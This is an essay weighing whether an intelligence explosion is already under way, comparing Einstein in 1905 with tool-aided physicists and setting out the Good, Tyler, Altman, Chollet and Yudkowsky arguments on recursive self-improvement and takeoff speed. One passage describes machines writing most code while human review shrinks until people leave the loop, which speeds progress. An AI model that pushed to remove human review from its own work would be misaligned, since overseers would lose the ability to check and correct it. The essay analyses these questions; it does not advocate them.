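# Has an intelligence explosion already happened? Human thinking amplified by tools, and the comparison with Einstein in 1905

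## What is being claimed, and the ideas it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design better machines set off a run of improvements that leaves human intelligence far behind. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. For decades most writers placed the explosion in the future, but some now place it in the present. One argument for this view starts from people instead of machines, and from how much more a person can work out with modern tools than anyone could a century ago. Whether this amounts to an explosion depends on how one defines "intelligence" and "explosion", and writers disagree about both.

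### Einstein in 1905 and a physicist today

In 1905 Albert Einstein was 26 and worked at the patent office in Bern. He had failed to get an academic post after graduating, according to Discover's *Tinker, Thinker, Inventor of the Modern World*, and he wrote his doctoral thesis, on ways of measuring molecules, while working at the office. He had pen and paper, the journals he could get, and friends to argue with. One of them, Michele Besso, is the only person Einstein thanked in the paper on relativity he published that year.

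The comparison is between Einstein in 1905 and a physicist today who is not especially gifted but has a laptop. The laptop can do algebra and integrals, run simulations or send them to a larger machine, and search a century of physics papers in seconds.

New tools have changed the daily work of theoretical physicists. Quanta Magazine's *The End of Theoretical Physics as We Know It* (2018) recounts that when mathematical software appeared in the 1980s, it mainly saved people from looking up integrals in printed tables. Physicists then realised that they could plot the answer without solving the integrals. In the 1990s many of their colleagues dismissed such results as "merely numerical", but that attitude has since faded. Physicists now rely on simulation to study how galaxies form and what happens when large atomic nuclei collide, and to calculate the masses of particles made of several quarks.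 In a Munich laboratory, they used a cloud of ultracold atoms to simulate a system they could not calculate, and settled a dispute by showing that particles like the Higgs can exist in two dimensions. The column predates the current generation of AI systems, so physicists now have more powerful tools than it describes.

The comparison is a thought experiment, and the argument people can build on it is short:

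1. A physicist with today's tools can do intellectual work that Einstein, with the tools of 1905, could not.
2. The tools that make the difference also help people to build better tools.
3. So intelligence is already exploding.

Step 1 is hard to deny if read narrowly, since nobody could have simulated a galaxy with a pen. But this does not show that the physicist with the laptop could have done what Einstein did. Most of the examples in the Quanta column involve working out what known equations imply, which is not what made Einstein's 1905 work famous. Step 2 is also sound in a limited sense, since engineers design each generation of computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips.

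The problem is getting from there to step 3, which requires two more assumptions. The first is that intelligence has grown when better tools let a person do more, even though the brain is the same. The second is that a loop in which tools help make tools is enough for an explosion.

### Good's explosion

Good had in mind a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...", which is more specific than a tool that makes tools. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called this an ultraintelligent machine and began from the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher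 David Chalmers treats this passage as the basic argument of the subject. In *The Singularity*, he restates it as a chain in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines, and adds that people now often call the result the singularity.

The trigger is therefore a machine, and Good required it to beat the cleverest human at everything. His argument does not strictly need that much. A machine that was better than people at designing machines but bad at writing poetry would start the same chain, and in 1959 Good himself had asked only for a machine good enough to design a better one. In either version, people stop doing the design work. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

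A laptop with algebra software meets neither condition. It is much closer to Good's view of ordinary computers. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he says that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people have the advantage in imagination. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

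The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", drew the same distinction. In the 1950s, John von Neumann had talked of accelerating progress that seemed to approach a singularity in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, judged that von Neumann was still thinking of "normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, the physicist's laptop is just one of those technical riches. Anyone who wants to keep step 3 must either apply Good's term to a process he did not describe, or show that a person with enough tools comes close to being the machine he had in mind.

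### Three things "explosion" can mean

Even people who agree on what is improving may mean different things by saying that it explodes.

The mildest meaning of "intelligence explosion" is exponential growth through feedback. If *I* is some measure of intellectual capability and grows at a rate proportional to its current level, then d*I*/d*t* = *rI*, and *I* doubles every (ln 2)/*r*. Savings that earn a fixed 2% a year grow in the same way. They double about every 35 years and eventually become enormous, but the percentage gain is the same each year. Feedback does not guarantee exponential growth, because growth can slow or stop if each round of improvement yields less than the last.

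A stronger meaning is growth whose proportional rate itself rises. If progress speeds up more than in proportion to capability, say d*I*/d*t* = *rI*², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes ten, the one after that five, and the whole infinite series fits into 40 years. No physical process can follow such a curve to its end, but growth could go very far before it hit a limit.

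The third meaning is a leap too fast for governments, companies or individuals to respond to. The shape of the growth curve matters less here than whether people can keep up. Exponential growth that doubled every day would be too fast, but growth with ever-shorter doubling times would leave time to respond for most of its course if the first doubling took a thousand years. People use this meaning when they discuss the speed of a takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it.

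Good's passage gives a reason to expect a loop and a very large gap at the end of it. It gives no growth law or timetable, which is partly why people have been able to use his phrase with all three meanings.

The Einstein comparison can support only a weaker claim than Good's argument does. It compares just two dates, 1905 and now, and a straight line, an exponential or an accelerating curve could each pass through two points. The comparison alone therefore cannot establish even steady exponential growth. To establish that, one would have to decide what to measure, then measure the pace of progress at several dates in between.

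### Amplifying a mind without changing the brain

The other assumption behind step 3 is that a gain from tools is a gain in intelligence. The literature on this is older than Good's paper and is about cognitive amplification, which is an increase in what a person can do intellectually that comes from tools, records or other people rather than from a changed brain.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, arrived at the idea of amplifying intelligence by comparing it with physical power. He observed that the real advance in physical power came when James Watt tapped the power in nature, though the Romans might have tried to breed stronger slaves. A modern workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower himself and commands a thousand, a ratio of ten thousand to one. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*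 (1956), Ashby wrote that a brain-worker with an intelligence-amplifier of the same ratio could bring an IQ of a million to his problems.

That number is a figure of speech. IQ ranks people against one another and has no true zero, so multiplying it by ten thousand gives nothing measurable. Ashby's underlying theory is more careful. He held that intelligence is fundamentally selection. Ideas are easy to produce, since any random process will generate the right answer somewhere among the wrong ones, and the hard part is picking it out. Selection is measured in bits, and one bit is a choice between two equal options. A man who knows two plumbers and decides to ring Green rather than Brown makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The man's small choice has led to a much larger one, and Ashby saw no reason why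 a machine could not do the secretary's part. His own Homeostat, a device of four interacting boxes, tried settings drawn from some 300,000 random combinations until four needles came to rest at the centre. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would do this.

Ashby's account of amplification in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) fits the physicist's laptop rather well. The designer of a crane knows that it does not truly amplify the operator's strength, because the power to lift the load comes from coal or oil. But to someone with ships to load, the amplification is real, and he may not be able to do the job without it. Ashby thought both of them were right. In the physicist's case, the coal is the work of the mathematicians and programmers who wrote the software. The physicist's intellect is more powerful when judged by what the physicist can now get done, but the added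 power comes from a great deal of stored human labour.

In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, kept a record of his own working hours to find out how much of thinking a machine could take over. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had plotted them. When he compared six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he needed several hours of calculation to put the data into the same form, and then a few seconds to see the answer.

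Licklider kept this record informally, only on himself, and admitted that the sample was inadequate. If his figure is right, a machine that did the whole 85 per cent instantly would have made him at most a little under seven times as fast. He found that his choice of what to attempt depended to an embarrassing extent on whether the clerical work was feasible, so better tools would also have changed which problems he took on.

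In the partnership Licklider foresaw, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, and described the partnership as an interim before that. On this account, amplification comes before anything like Good's machine. One study group's estimates suggested that the partnership would last about 15 years, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

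The engineer Douglas Engelbart went furthest in specifying what becomes more intelligent. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he listed four means by which a culture extends what people can do with their native abilities: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He analyzed the whole system of a trained human being with their language, artifacts and methods, which he abbreviated to H-LAM/T. He said explicitly that native intelligence stays the same. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, of which the brain is one component.

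To show how much thinking can depend on a simple tool, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing came out slower, larger and less precise. He asked what would have become of record-keeping, calculation and long written argument in a civilisation that had nothing better. Better tools can have the opposite effect. A machine that made it easy to copy and rearrange text would change how people draft. That would let them keep more complicated files and, in turn, adopt still more complicated methods. Engelbart thought that human tools for thinking had developed this way since the first human brain, and wrote that in a very real sense "the development of 'artificial intelligence' has been going on for centuries". His argument is conceptual, with the brick as its one small experiment, and he gave no estimate of how fast the process runs. His own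 laboratory later built and used tools like those he described, and no takeoff followed.

Engelbart's unit turns the argument's opening comparison into one between two people with their tools. Einstein in the patent office had German, calculus, printed journals, training in physics and his friend Besso. Comparing him with a physicist who has a laptop shows a difference in aided performance, meaning what a person achieves with the tools of the day. Their unaided performance, meaning what each could do with the brain alone, may differ little or may favour Einstein. How large the gain in intelligence looks therefore depends on the baseline, the human performance used for comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for one, includes the tools of the day in his baseline.

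Some people hold that an intelligence explosion is already under way. They count the gains of people and their tools together, and see the feedback between the two as the process Good predicted. Others accept that this feedback lets civilisation improve itself, but deny that it is an explosion, because it has run for centuries at a pace people could live with. A third group holds that better tools are not a takeoff at all. They reserve "takeoff" for a machine that improves its own intelligence, the prospect that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dispute in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

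## The view that an intelligence explosion is already under way

Tim Tyler's essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, written when machines could not yet program well, makes the fullest case that the explosion has already begun. Tyler accepts that no ultraintelligent machine was in sight, but he argues that Good was wrong to tie the explosion to the arrival of one, an event he thinks has no special importance. Machines have overtaken people in one field after another for decades, rather than in everything at once, and a machine of "roughly human-level" intelligence would in practice be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. There is therefore no single date when machines pass people, so Tyler thinks that Good's threshold does not "carve nature at the joints", meaning that it does not mark a real division.

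### The man-machine symbiosis

Tyler argues that an intelligence explosion needs an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. He thinks one already exists and calls it "the man-machine symbiosis". Licklider had used almost the same words for a working partnership between people and computers, but Tyler means the whole civilisation of people and machines. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery, so the system already depends on its existing machines to make new ones. Machines have taken over parts of programming too. Tyler started out writing machine code on a computer with 32K of memory, most of which held the screen image, and he spent a lot of his time making programs fit. Compilers now translate high-level languages into machine code, and other programs reorganise code, find errors and run tests.

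Tyler rejects as a fallacy the objection that people still design the machines and are not getting any smarter. He argues that networks of people design processors with the help of machines, and that both the networks and the machines keep improving. Yudkowsky had granted that people with direct brain-computer interfaces might set off an explosion by using their improved minds to design better interfaces. Tyler replies that people have had brain-computer interfaces for decades, in the form of keyboards, mice, eyes and hands. When the engineer Eric Drexler asked for proof that an intelligent self-improving system could exist, Tyler pointed to civilisation. The AI researcher François Chollet uses the same example to argue the opposite case.

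Tyler also doubts that progress will leap when people finally drop out of the loop. He expects machines to be writing most of the code by then, so progress will already be fast, and people to review their work less and less often. This gradual handover has begun much as he forecast. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), AI systems had started to automate research by August 2026, while people still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

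A gradual handover of work from people to machines can still produce a sharp acceleration. Suppose machines do their share almost instantly, and human review takes a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. The job then runs ten times as fast. If people cut the review to a hundredth of the original time, the job runs a hundred times as fast, and at a thousandth, a thousand times as fast. The last small steps in removing people would bring the largest gains in speed, unless something else, such as building hardware, slowed the work.

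### How much rests on the definitions

Tyler defines intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into motor output to attain goals with limited resources. By an explosion he means exponential growth due to a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb. Much of his conclusion follows from these two definitions. His definition of intelligence does not mention brains, so a physicist with a laptop is more intelligent than the same physicist without one, and a company can be more intelligent than any of its staff. This supplies one of the two assumptions that the Einstein comparison lacked, that a gain from tools is a gain in intelligence. His definition of an explosion largely supplies the other, because exponential growth is the weakest meaning of the word, and a loop in which tools help make tools could well produce it.

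Tyler's evidence that intelligence in his sense has grown exponentially is weak. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago, and that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Tyler concludes that the explosion has been going on for millions of years. But the size of a nervous system doesn't measure skill at attaining goals; the sperm whale, for example, has the largest brain on Earth. Moravec's two rates also differ by a factor of about ten million, so they cannot describe one steady exponential. Anyone who expects a much faster explosion in the future could cite the same figures as a precedent.

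Tyler has a better argument about Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing power doubling every couple of years or less. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) offered a deliberately naive calculation. If researchers of constant speed can double the speed of computers every 18 months, then once the researchers themselves run on computers, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months. In his *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Tyler objected that the researchers behind Moore's law never had a constant speed. Their DNA stayed the same, but they had better education, better software and eventually the internet. The historical trend therefore already includes the help that computer designers got from computers.

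This correction is fair, and it weakens the case for a sudden takeoff, since more help from machines may be needed just to keep chips improving at the same rate. It also limits Tyler's own claim. If designers have had ever more powerful help and the doubling time has not shortened, then chips must have become harder to improve about as fast as the help has grown. In that case, decades of feedback have produced only steady exponential growth.

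### Vinge's PhD with a workstation

Vinge insisted on superhuman intellect, but he thought it could come from people combined with machines or from biology, as well as from machines alone. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four ways this might happen. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that their users could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge called the two routes that join people to machines intelligence amplification, and he thought it was already happening, mostly unrecognized by its developers. He held that every improvement in people's ability to get or share information was, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence.

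Vinge's example was a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even one with no network connection. He guessed that this team "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence", but described no trial. Such tests are designed to rank people who work without help. If someone looks up the vocabulary and runs a program on the number puzzles, the score no longer measures what it was meant to measure. A perfect score would show that the test was too easy for the pair, but not how far their ability exceeded it or whether they could think of anything new.

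Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI on its own, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. He expected the most from the internet, which he thought "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not had the help of the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups.

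Even so, Vinge did not think the singularity had arrived. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw the scholar at the workstation as being at an early stage of one route to it. Vinge agrees with Tyler that tools add to intelligence, but he does not think the gains so far are enough.

### An event that is already over

If tools and organisation count, the largest change may lie in the past. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi places the singularity in the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and considers it finished by the end of 1918. He finds in this period the features people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Daily life and ways of thinking changed so much that people became disoriented, old limits of distance and time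 fell away, and people embraced their fusion with machines. In place of superhuman minds, he points to the market system and modern bureaucracy, which he describes as vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control with a drive to expand.

Shalizi introduced this idea as a "semi-crank pet notion". By his dates, Einstein wrote his 1905 papers during the singularity, while working for one of its bureaucracies, and the physicist with the laptop lives after it. Shalizi also says that these systems are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence. His checklist therefore fits an upheaval as large as a singularity, but leaves out the rise in intelligence that was central to Good's and Vinge's accounts.

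The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued for a similar date in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, using his mother's life as an example. She was born in a small town in western Kentucky, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city, which the family made once a year when they sold the tobacco crop. She lived to hear Caruso on a record and Roosevelt on the radio, and to fly to New York in three hours. Two weeks before she died, her daughter telephoned from Thailand. Bisson argues that nobody born later has seen the world change so much. He thinks the curve of change began to rise 500 years ago with printing, shot up around 1900, and has since begun to flatten into an S. In his view, later airliners were already implicit in the DC-3, and the iPod in the Victrola.

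Bisson has a good case on travel. He notes that his mother's town was an hour from the city by Ford and still is. But he was wrong about computers, which he described as "off-loads" of human memory and mathematics that "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". In August 2026, Axios reported OpenAI's claim that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

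### Versions that mean AI

People who now say that the explosion has begun usually mean AI in particular. They think it began a few years ago at most, so a physicist with a laptop in 2015 came before it, just as Einstein did.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He reported that scientists were already telling OpenAI they were two or three times as productive as before AI, and he thought the most important use of this gain was to speed up AI research. He conceded that this is different from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", a process in which a system's gains make it better at producing further gains. He also saw feedback loops in the money AI earns, which pays for more computing infrastructure, and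 in robots, which he expected to build other robots before long.

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can get back out. This image does not fit well with Altman's description, in the same essay, of progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, including 1905, and has no special point at which a takeoff starts. A takeoff in the 2020s would require a change in the growth rate, and Altman's only relevant figure comes from what scientists told him about their own productivity.

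Fortune (2025) reported that people on social media hotly debated Altman's claim. A year later, other heads of AI companies were saying similar things. Axios quoted Elon Musk as saying "We are in the Singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed the world only in its "foothills". Their opinions carry some weight because they see unreleased systems before almost anyone else, but they also raise money on the prospect they describe. The Axios report also noted that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement.

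In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion, 2026), the economist Noah Smith focuses on the level that machines have reached, rather than on growth as Altman does. He observes that a hundred years ago people would have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. When computers became far better than people at both, people began to keep the word for what machines still could not do, such as using language. Language models can now do those things at a roughly human level, and they still have the speed and memory of a computer. Smith concludes that this combination is already superintelligent. It can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which no person can do.

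In Smith's own examples, much of this comes from the older abilities. In the 1970s mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem by checking a very large number of cases. In the months before he wrote, AI tools had helped to move about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems into the "solved" column. Most of that help was a kind of literature search, though in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. Smith also thinks AI may never become much better than people at judgement and intuition. That is hard to reconcile with Good's picture of machines that leave human intelligence far behind, and it means Smith can believe in superintelligence without believing in an explosion. According to a later Noahpinion post, AI had not significantly disrupted employment, and productivity growth had been fairly robust but not amazing.

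Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a paper in *Science*, that there have been several intelligence explosions, and that each created a larger social unit that could think rather than improving the individual brain. Primates came to live in bigger groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the system was more intelligent than he was. They say language models learn from the accumulated record of all this and extend the sequence. Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, had already concluded in a chapter of his book, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, that humanity is "already collectively superintelligent".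 He cites a study in which most people could not correctly draw where the frame, pedals and chain of a bicycle go.

The newest evidence from Evans and his co-workers comes from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working before they answer. Each model's working resembled a debate among several speakers who questioned and corrected one another. By prompting and strengthening this debate, the researchers showed that it helps explain why such models do better on hard problems. Models also developed more of it when their training rewarded only correct answers. This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but it has no bearing on how fast intelligence is growing. Evans and colleagues write that the explosion is "already here", but elsewhere in the same paper they treat it as still to come. They use "explosion" to mean the arrival of a new kind of collective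 thinker, however long that takes.

### If all technology counts, what would not?

These writers give widely different dates. Tyler traces the explosion back to the first brains. The author Max Bennett, whom Agüera y Arcas cites, thinks the singularity happened over the past several thousand years, as language and writing allowed culture to accumulate. Shalizi puts its end in 1918, and Altman puts the start of the takeoff in the 2020s. They cannot all be dating the same event, and a term that applies to all these periods may not be very informative about the present one.

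Tyler's definition excludes a society that loses skills as fast as it gains them, one whose inventions make life easier without helping anyone to invent, and growth that slows as ideas run out. His claim could therefore be false, so it is not empty. But the definition excludes very little of the past two centuries, because any economy that grew by a steady 2% a year thanks to its own inventions would meet it.

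Tyler's comparison with a nuclear bomb helps show what is missing. Yudkowsky uses the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes, by which time it had doubled 14 times and grown about 16,000-fold.

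The pile's output grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. In a bomb, *k* may be around 2.3. Both the pile and the bomb meet Tyler's definition of an explosion because both grow exponentially through a chain reaction, but the pile grew slowly enough for Fermi to stand in the same room.

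Yudkowsky applies the same idea to intelligence, with *k* as a reinvestment factor, the size of the further gain that each unit of gain produces in the next round. He calls the result a "fizzle" if *k* is below 1 and "combustion" if it is slightly above 1, and he describes the roughly exponential growth of the world economy as combustion. He keeps "explosion" for a *k* well above 1 combined with a short generation time, the time that one round takes. An AI would have a short generation time if it improved itself by rewriting its software, but not if it had to wait for a new chip factory.

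Tyler could reply that this boundary is no more natural than Good's, and Yudkowsky says that the three cases are points along a spectrum. But differences of degree can matter a great deal, as they do between a nuclear pile and a nuclear bomb. Tyler's evidence that machines help to make machines shows that a loop exists, and the growth that followed suggests a *k* of at least about 1, but this evidence does not show that the loop has ever grown explosively, like the chain reaction in a bomb.

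In *Evolutionary Transition*, Agüera y Arcas uses another criterion, the idea of a major evolutionary transition, which he borrows from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, entities that could once reproduce independently can do so only as part of a larger whole. They divide the labour between them, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted only eight transitions in the history of life. Most tools, such as a better pencil, would not qualify because people can still live without them.

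Agüera y Arcas does count farming, cities and industry, and thinks AI may be next. To show how dependent people have become, he imagines a nuclear weapon that destroys electronics across the United States. He expects that this would quickly have caused mass death in 2024, but no catastrophe in 1924, when only half of American households had electricity. This criterion would let someone who counts technology in general explain why the steam engine matters more than the pencil. But it measures dependence, and people could depend completely on machines that had stopped improving.

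Altman's main argument limits the claim to AI that helps to build better AI. This excludes far more and is much closer to what Good described. However, the Einstein comparison no longer supports the claim, because the physicist already had the advantage over Einstein in algebra, simulation and looking things up in 2015, before any of the systems Altman has in mind existed.

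## The view that civilisation improves itself without exploding

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, agrees with Tyler that civilisation is an intelligent system that improves itself, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that people have been extending their intelligence with tools for thousands of years, that this has produced steady progress, and that machines cleverer than people will join the process without changing its pace. Yudkowsky answered him almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

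### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet starts from the claim that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, humans and octopuses each have an intelligence specialised for being what they are. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would last more than a few days at the bottom of the sea.

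Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over worlds without any patterns, whereas the real world has them. He gives the example of predicting coin flips with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Someone who knows in advance that a coin lands heads 73% of the time will predict better at first, but Laplace's rule gets close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips, and it would work just as well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads for every flip. Some minds therefore cope with a wider range of problems than others, which is why humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon.

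This answers the claim that general intelligence does not exist, but not the weaker claim that any mind needs experience of the world before it can do much. Yudkowsky accepts the weaker claim but asks how much experience a mind needs and how long it takes to get. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and became far better than any person. But a computer can simulate a game of Go and determine at once who won. Nobody can run a drug trial that way, so the example shows only that a machine can gain experience quickly where it can simulate the task.

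Chollet then argues that people's surroundings, rather than their brains, now limit their intelligence. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He also argues that if brainpower determined what people could do, those with the highest IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky thinks the differences in intelligence between people are too small to support this argument. The failure of even the brightest chimpanzees to build a rocket doesn't show that humans can't.

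The entrepreneur Florent Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, answers Chollet with the example of Einstein, who was working in a patent office in 1905. Many physicists then had more time, better access to papers and more colleagues, and some had laboratories. If circumstances were the bottleneck, one of them should have found special relativity first. The example counts against Chollet, and is also awkward for anyone who thinks better tools would have made the difference in 1905. However, an equally talented clerk in 1805 could not have written Einstein's paper, because it starts from James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which did not yet exist. Individual talent seems to determine who first makes a discovery that circumstances have put within reach. Crivello partly accepts this. He attributes 99% of a person's power over their environment to the century of their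 birth, but thinks good brains are the scarce resource at the frontier of knowledge.

### Where the intelligence is

The third step is that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and other people. Chollet thinks a scientist's own thinking may matter no more to a breakthrough than one transistor does to a chip. No single brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Civilisation may do so, but he thinks the resulting machine, like any person, would be unable to do the same alone.

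Other writers share much of this picture. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity, which they say has not changed much in humans, and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems with tools. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, regard modern people as already superintelligent compared with people before technology, and do not attribute the difference to biology. They use the comparison to distinguish intelligence from power. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang describes a technological explosion made by billions of people using cognitive tools. De Vries reports in *Until Its Time Comes* that Chiang places recursive self-improvement in civilisation as a whole, not in individuals.

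So far, these writers differ from Tyler mainly in what they are willing to call an intelligence explosion. They disagree with Yudkowsky about the future. Yudkowsky accepts that civilisation contains a feedback loop but thinks that what matters, as in his nuclear examples, is how fast the loop runs. He calls it a fallacy to reason that something is harmless because it has precedents. Hydrogen bombs and supernovae both release energy by fusing light elements, and people have lived with hydrogen bombs for decades, but it doesn't follow that they could live with a nearby supernova.

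Yudkowsky argues that one mind can outdo a crowd, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters. Crivello similarly notes that when 1.2 million people played a single game of Pokémon together over the internet, they took 394 hours to finish what a child can finish in about 25. Both examples suit the argument unusually well, because a game allows only one move at a time and the crowd has to agree on it. Civilisation gets most of its strength from people doing different jobs at once, as the thousands of firms that supply a chip factory do.

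Chollet also wrote that brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times faster, whereas computers a thousand times faster might speed it up by a factor of five at most. If researchers kept working as they do now, a 50-fold gain would be possible only if everything except thinking took up at most 2% of their time. Yudkowsky expects them to adapt by running smaller experiments that finish sooner. Much of his disagreement with Chollet is about whether people can work around bottlenecks in this way.

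### Is progress a straight line?

Chollet finally argues that all this self-improvement has produced only roughly linear progress, meaning about the same amount in each period. His reasoning comes from the earlier *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), which notes that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judges that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less. He concludes that discoveries get harder to make about as fast as resources grow, so the two effects cancel out.

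He backs this up with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive in turn with 100 points of effort each, which they spend on the remaining discoveries with the highest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but the first drop is 61% and the second only 21%, so these three figures do not fall by a constant percentage. The decline follows from the set-up, because the stock of discoveries is finite and the best ones go first. Chollet says that with an infinite stock, progress would be proportional to effort. He had no data for the model and told readers to treat it as something they had read on a random blog.

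He then applies the same idea to an AI that does AI research and rewrites itself. Its *n*th discovery adds *K*/*f*ⁿ to its knowledge, where *f* is greater than 1, so each discovery adds less than the one before. The total added can never exceed *K*/(*f* − 1), however many discoveries it makes. The AI works faster as it learns more, but its speed levels off as its knowledge does, and progress fades towards zero.

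That ceiling depends on *f*. If *f* is 2, all future discoveries together are worth no more than *K*. If it is 1.01, they are worth 100 times *K*, and the AI could improve enormously before it stalled. Chollet himself allows that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available. Yudkowsky points out that a supernova is not infinitely hot, and an intelligence explosion would likewise still be an explosion if it eventually stopped.

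Chollet also says that an AI could sustain linear progress, or do better, if its computing resources grew fast enough. This concession may matter more than he suggests. As Crivello observes, a company with one AI researcher could run a million copies of it, which nobody can do with a talented person. If so, the supply of researchers would grow as fast as companies could build chips to run them, and progress could be faster than linear even under Chollet's own model.

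In the 2017 essay, Chollet says the slowdown happens because the parts of a larger system are harder to coordinate, scientists need longer training as knowledge grows, and their fields become narrower. In an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he adds that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that some of these are problems with human brains. Every child has to start learning from scratch, while a program can copy what another has learned. That would remove the need for long training, but it would not help if the remaining discoveries were harder to make.

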